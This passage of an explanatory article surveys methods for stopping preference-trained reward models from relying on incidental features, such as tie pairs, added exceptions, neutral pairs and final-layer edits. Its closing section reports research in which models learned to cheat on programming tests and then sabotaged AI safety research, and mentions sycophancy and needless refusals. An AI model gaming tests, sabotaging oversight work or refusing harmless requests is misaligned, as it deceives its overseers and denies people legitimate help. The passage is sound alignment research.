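| Half ties, between different requests | 0.49 | 0.21 | 83% |
| Half ties, each one request worded two ways | 0.65 | 0.14 | 91% |
| A quarter extra exceptions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 92% |
| Half extra exceptions | 0.73 | −0.03 | 96% |

Rewording one request works better than pairing two different requests because the model's errors in estimating urgency are more likely to cancel out. If the model underestimates how urgent a message is, it may well make the same mistake about a reworded version. With two different requests, the errors create an apparent gap in urgency that isn't there. Training on random labels for these pairs reduces the model's reliance on its urgency estimates, which is why the weight on urgency starts to fall again when half the data are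 ties of this kind. Even with a very large share of such ties, formality's weight would stay above 0.28 times urgency's.

Ties can also raise the weight on relevant features, as the table shows. A model that couldn't detect formality would give urgency a weight of 0.74, and ties between reworded requests move the weight towards that figure. Moya and colleagues saw the same effect in a linear simulation, where adding ties moved the relevant weights about 80% of the way from their original values to the values they would have had without incidental features.

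The two requests needn't be exactly equal. If a quarter of the training cases were ties between different requests whose urgency typically differs by half a unit, the weights would be 0.48 and 0.31, only slightly worse than with exact ties. Moya and colleagues found similar results in simulations with near ties, as long as the relevant differences were small compared with the incidental ones.

### Networks and hotels

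The theory covers models that add up fixed features, so Moya and colleagues also tested a neural network. They passed relevant and incidental features through a fixed random network that mixed them, then trained a second network on the result. When they reversed the incidental features, the second network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs.

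Another measure from the same experiment makes the improvement look smaller. The network was more accurate on pairs where the incidental features agreed with true quality than on pairs where they conflicted, and this gap fell from about 70 to 45 percentage points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a gap of 45 points means the network got at most about 55% of the conflicting pairs right. That is hard to reconcile with 70% accuracy on a test made up mostly of conflicts, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

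The researchers also fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO to choose between two hotels for a traveller. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities decided which hotel was better. The street number, lobby size, number of employees and several other details were not in the formula but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The researchers used 5,000 ordinary pairs and made ties from hotels of nearly equal quality. In "contrasting" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most impressive incidental details and the other had the least impressive. In "matching" ties, the slightly better hotel also had slightly better incidental details. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

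| Training data | Details track quality | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% matching ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% contrasting ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The extra training examples that ties added don't explain the improvement, because both kinds of tie added the same number and models trained on the contrasting kind did much better on the reversed test. In a separate series with five runs per setting, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 11 points, about half the gain from making 50% of the data ties. The models probably still relied on the details somewhat, since a model that ignored them should have done about equally well on all three tests.

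This is good evidence that the method works when developers can construct pairs of equally good answers. The researchers knew the formula for quality and which details were incidental, so they never had to determine whether two real answers were equally good.

### Who decides that two options are equal

Readers of the work raised the problem that a person who collects ties may not be able to tell whether two options are equally good or only look that way. If they only look equally good, training on the tie teaches the model to be indifferent to a real difference in quality.

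In the relief example, suppose the person collecting ties is swayed by formality and calls two requests equal when the formal one is really 0.3 units less urgent. With a quarter of such ties between different requests, the weights are 0.51 for urgency and 0.33 for formality. Formality still loses weight, but less than with true ties. If the person treats formality as worth a full unit of urgency, the weights are 0.44 for urgency and 0.45 for formality, which makes the assistant worse than it was with no ties.

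The researchers reply that tie training can still bring a model closer to its trainers' best judgement than hasty labels would. A small team could study some pairs carefully and pick out those whose two options are equally good on reflection but make different first impressions. Training on these ties would reduce the weight the model gives to first impressions, but it would not remove a bias that the team shares.

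When two options are nearly equal, a coin flip is a better way to pick the winner than the careful team's judgement. A small bias is most likely to decide a judgement when the options are this close, so the team would tend to pick the more formal one, whereas a coin flip favors neither. The coin flip does give up the little information about the relevant features that a correct label would carry.

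Labeling two options in a moral choice as equal requires a judgment about which features matter. A doctor who would toss a coin to decide whether to save a 30-year-old or a 70-year-old can label that pair a tie, and training on it would reduce the weight the model gives to age, but a doctor who wants to save the most years of life would consider the label an error. Ties can also teach a model to ignore a feature in settings where it matters. For example, a tie between two hospital patients of different nationalities may teach a model to ignore nationality in a consulate, unless the training data also include consular cases in which nationality matters.

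An approver who can't choose between two options may not think they are exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang illustrates this with small improvements. Someone who can't say whether a career in law is better than one in music may still be unable to say after the legal salary rises slightly, although the rise clearly improves the legal career. A reward model gives each option a single number, so it can't score both legal careers as exactly equal to the musical one and still rank one legal career above the other. If developers record both comparisons as ties, training will push the model somewhat toward ignoring the improvement. The effect should be small for small improvements, for the same reason that near ties work.

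### Choosing the ties that matter

If a model already gives two equally good responses the same score, adding them as a tie changes nothing. In their October 2026 follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues work out which ties are worth adding. They train a model on ordinary pairs alone and use it to score a pool of ties. Then they train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the chosen ties.

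They compare two ways of choosing ties. The first uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on incidental features. This takes a lot of computation, and it showed that some ties increase reliance, because adjusting one incidental weight also shifts others. The second picks the ties with the largest gap in score, which requires only running the model on them. If the incidental differences in the pool follow a bell curve, this rule gives the best expected result of any rule based only on the gaps. In linear simulations, 100 ties chosen this way were as effective as about 300 random ones.

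They then tested both rules on language models, including on a new version of the hotel task. With ordinary pairs only, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right 30.5% of the time when they reversed the details. Adding 500 random ties from a pool of 2,000 raised this to 74.6%, and adding the 500 with the largest gaps instead raised it to 92.1%. In a single run, Qwen3-4B, a larger model, scored 12.7%, 27.2% and 62.6% in the same three conditions.

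The other task comes closer to a moral choice. Its pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers, and the safe answer was always the preferred one. For example, when a user asked for the answer key to a licensing exam for heavy machinery, the safe answer declined and the unsafe one supplied a link. The researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into both answers, and in about 97% of training pairs the safe answer had more of them. On pairs that reversed this pattern, Llama picked the safe answer 59.3% of the time after training with 500 random ties and 68.4% with 500 chosen ones. Training with the whole pool of ties raised this to about 75% but lowered accuracy on the original pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%.

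Adding ties worked less well when the researchers continued training the existing hotel model on the full pool instead of starting from scratch. The model's accuracy on the reversed test was 80%, compared with 95% for the one trained from scratch. Its choices had improved, but its average squared score gap on pairs that differed only in incidental details was higher than before the ties were added. Developers who find an unwanted weight in a finished model may therefore have to repeat the preference training.

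Choosing ties by their gap in score could also go wrong outside these tests. The researchers made each tie by changing known incidental details in one response, so a large gap could only come from those details. In a pool of ties that people had judged to be equal, some of the largest gaps would come from real differences in quality that the judges had missed, so the rule would favour pairs that weren't really ties. Rechecking the chosen pairs would take little work, since there are only a few hundred.

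### Adding the missing exceptions

Developers who know which feature worries them can add pairs in which the better option lacks it, like the exceptions in the relief archive. Per pair, these exceptions reduce the feature's weight more than ties do. In the table above, formality's weight falls to 0.10 when extra exceptions make up a quarter of the data, but stays at 0.25 or more when ties make up a quarter instead.

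Exceptions also need more care than ties. A tie stops having an effect once the model is indifferent to formality, but exceptions keep shifting the model against it. If extra exceptions make up more than 44% of the data, formality becomes more common among the losing requests than the winning ones, and the model starts to penalize formal requests. A test designed to catch a preference for formality might miss this new fault.

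The obvious moral application of this approach is reducing needless refusals. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's developers added training examples that paired helpful answers with harmless requests resembling harmful ones. To do this, developers have to know that alarming words trigger the needless refusals, or at least be able to recognise the requests that get refused.

Exceptions may be hard to find, so developers often write them by editing existing answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* trained preference models on edited answers that exaggerated features such as length, jargon and vagueness. On one measure, the models' mismatch with people's choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their performance on a general test stayed about the same. That is a modest improvement, given that the researchers had named every feature beforehand. Edits can also change more than intended, as they often did when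 language models rewrote loan applications for Arcuschin and colleagues.

### Neutral pairs without a list of incidental features

Tianqi Liu and colleagues found a way to make something like ties without knowing which features are incidental. In robust reward model training (RRM), published in 2024, they take two answers written for other prompts and label them as equally good for the current prompt, since neither answers it. If one is longer or opens with an apology, the reward model learns that this doesn't make it better. They also pair an answer to the current prompt with an answer to a different one and label the first as better.

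RRM raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a general test, from 80.6% to 84.2%. In chat, a model trained with DPO on preferences from the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% against a reference model, up from 33.5%.

Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because answers to different prompts usually differ in relevant features too. This could matter in moral cases. If one borrowed answer is kind and the other cruel, neither helps the user, but the cruel one is still worse, and labelling them as equal would reduce the model's weight on kindness. The published results concern general quality, so they don't show how large this effect is.

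In 2025 Pragya Srivastava, Harman Singh and colleagues introduced Crome, which starts from the relevant features instead. A language model lists what makes an answer to a given question good, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of those respects. The method also adds neutral pairs, which differ mainly in other ways and are labelled as ties. On RewardBench, Crome raised reward models' average accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points, with the largest gain on safety questions. For moral decisions, listing the relevant features, such as urgency, consent and harm, may be easier than listing the irrelevant ones, which are endless. But if the language model leaves out a relevant feature, the neutral pairs can teach the reward model to ignore it.

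### Asking about the right cases

Developers can also choose which cases to send to the approver. Adding 800 exceptions to 1,000 ordinary archive pairs would remove the correlation between formality and urgency. Developers could find about 800 exceptions by searching 8,000 unlabelled pairs, then have the approver judge only those.

Developers can find the exceptions without first identifying formality as the incidental feature. In 2022 Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn described DivDis, a method that trains several predictors to fit the same labelled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled cases. Labels for the cases where they disagree are then used to choose which predictor to keep. If one predictor went by urgency and another by formality, they would disagree on exactly the exceptions. De Haan and colleagues similarly asked an expert about the situations in which their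 masks led to the most different actions.

DivDis was a method for classification. According to Moya and colleagues, methods that choose comparisons for preference training usually have other aims, such as reducing annotation costs or uncertainty. Pursuing these aims can turn up exceptions, but not reliably. If a model is confidently wrong about urgent requests written informally, selecting the cases it is uncertain about will miss them. And if every urgent request in the archive is formal, no search will find an exception, so someone has to write informal ones.

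### Removing the feature from the reward model

The remaining approaches leave the verdicts and cases alone and change how the reward model uses them. Yang and colleagues built CausalRM, which splits the numbers that describe an answer into two parts, much as ReCouPLe does, but without a stated reason to guide the split. It trains several components at once:

- The layer that produces the score sees only the part intended for relevant features. A penalty discourages this part from carrying more information than it needs to predict the verdict.
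- An opposing network tries to predict the verdict from the other part. Training adjusts the split to make this network fail, which moves any useful information into the relevant part.
- A decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers from both parts together, so that the leftover part has to keep the information that doesn't predict verdicts.

The method doesn't require anyone to name the incidental features, but it sorts features by whether they predict the verdict, and in the relief archive formality predicts it very well. The opposing network could use formality to succeed, so training would move formality into the part that determines the score. The objective does not distinguish a feature that causes approval from one that accompanies it.

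In practice, CausalRM did better than this argument implies. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then tested the reward models on answers where the phrase was uninformative. Compared with training on unaltered data, an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, an earlier method that only limits information lost 4.0, and CausalRM lost 1.7. Most of the benefit may therefore come from limiting information, which penalizes keeping a cue that adds little to the others. Formality would add a lot when the model detects urgency poorly, so the model might still use it.

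The tests included preferences about harmlessness, which are close to moral verdicts. CausalRM matched people's preferences on 75.2% of these pairs, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary reward model. Yang and colleagues also used each reward model to train a language model and had an AI judge compare the answers. On the harmlessness prompts, the model trained with CausalRM won 56% of comparisons and lost 13%. These results don't show which features the models stopped using.

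Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, avoid retraining altogether. They edit only the weights of the final layer, which turns a reward model's internal numbers into a score. Developers must first list the features that might need correcting, such as length, confidence, hedging and flattery. For each one, the method finds a direction *C* in which the internal numbers tend to move when the feature is stronger, and changes the weights *w* to

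$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

The method sets the strength λ to the value that changes scores most without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on held-back pairs. For a new set of answers, it chooses which edits to apply based on which features most affect the scores. This doesn't require knowing which answers are better, and a sample of 100 gave the same choice as the full set 89% of the time.

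Across five reward models, a combination of edits raised average accuracy from 53% to 61% on one test of bias, from 33% to 51% on another, and from 67% to 74% on a third. RRM-style retraining raised it by 4 to 5 points on each. Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models with an edited reward model. An AI judge rated these models' answers as less wordy, less sycophantic, and about as good or better than those of models trained with the unedited reward model. None of the three tests focused on moral choices.

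The relief example shows that such edits can overcorrect. In the archive, internal numbers that represent urgency also move when formality is stronger, so *C* is roughly (0.8, 1). Applied at λ = 1 to weights of 0.50 for urgency and 0.40 for formality, the edit gives 0.11 and −0.09. This removes all correlation between the score and formality, but only by penalising formal requests to offset their greater urgency. A strength of 0.82 would reduce the weight on formality to zero and leave 0.18 on urgency, which is enough to rank requests correctly if nothing else affects the score. Developers wouldn't find that value by testing on held-back pairs from the same archive, because formality helps to predict the verdict there. To tune the edit, they would need some exceptions to that pattern.

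### Naming the unwanted trait during training

In 2025 two groups of researchers independently proposed inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with training prompts telling the model that it always speaks Spanish. When they left out that instruction after training, the model still answered in capitals, but mostly in English.

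The likely explanation resembles credit assignment. If the prompt already makes Spanish answers probable, training has little left to change, so the model's general habits shift less. Instructions that elicited a trait more strongly before training also tended to suppress it better afterwards. For the relief assistant, developers might add "Give priority to formally worded requests" to every training prompt. The instruction would then account for much of the preference for formal requests in the training examples, so the model's default weight on formality should grow less.

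Developers must be able to describe the trait, and the model must be able to produce it on request. The other group, Nevan Wichers and colleagues, applied the method to several faults, including programs written to pass specific tests, agreement with users' mistakes, and restaurant reviews in which an incidental topic accompanied high ratings. Both groups trained models on answers to imitate, not on verdicts. The method could work differently in reinforcement learning, where the instruction also affects what the model writes during training and may make the unwanted behaviour more common.

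Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried it in reinforcement learning the same year. Their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging AI safety research. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the models still cheated but misbehaved 75% to 90% less in the other tests. Cheating and sabotage are closer to moral conduct than hotels or emojis are, and the result suggests that the meaning a model attaches to a rewarded action affects what else it learns from the reward. But the experiment tested whether bad behaviour spread from one setting to others, not how much weight a model gave to an incidental feature when choosing between two people who needed help.
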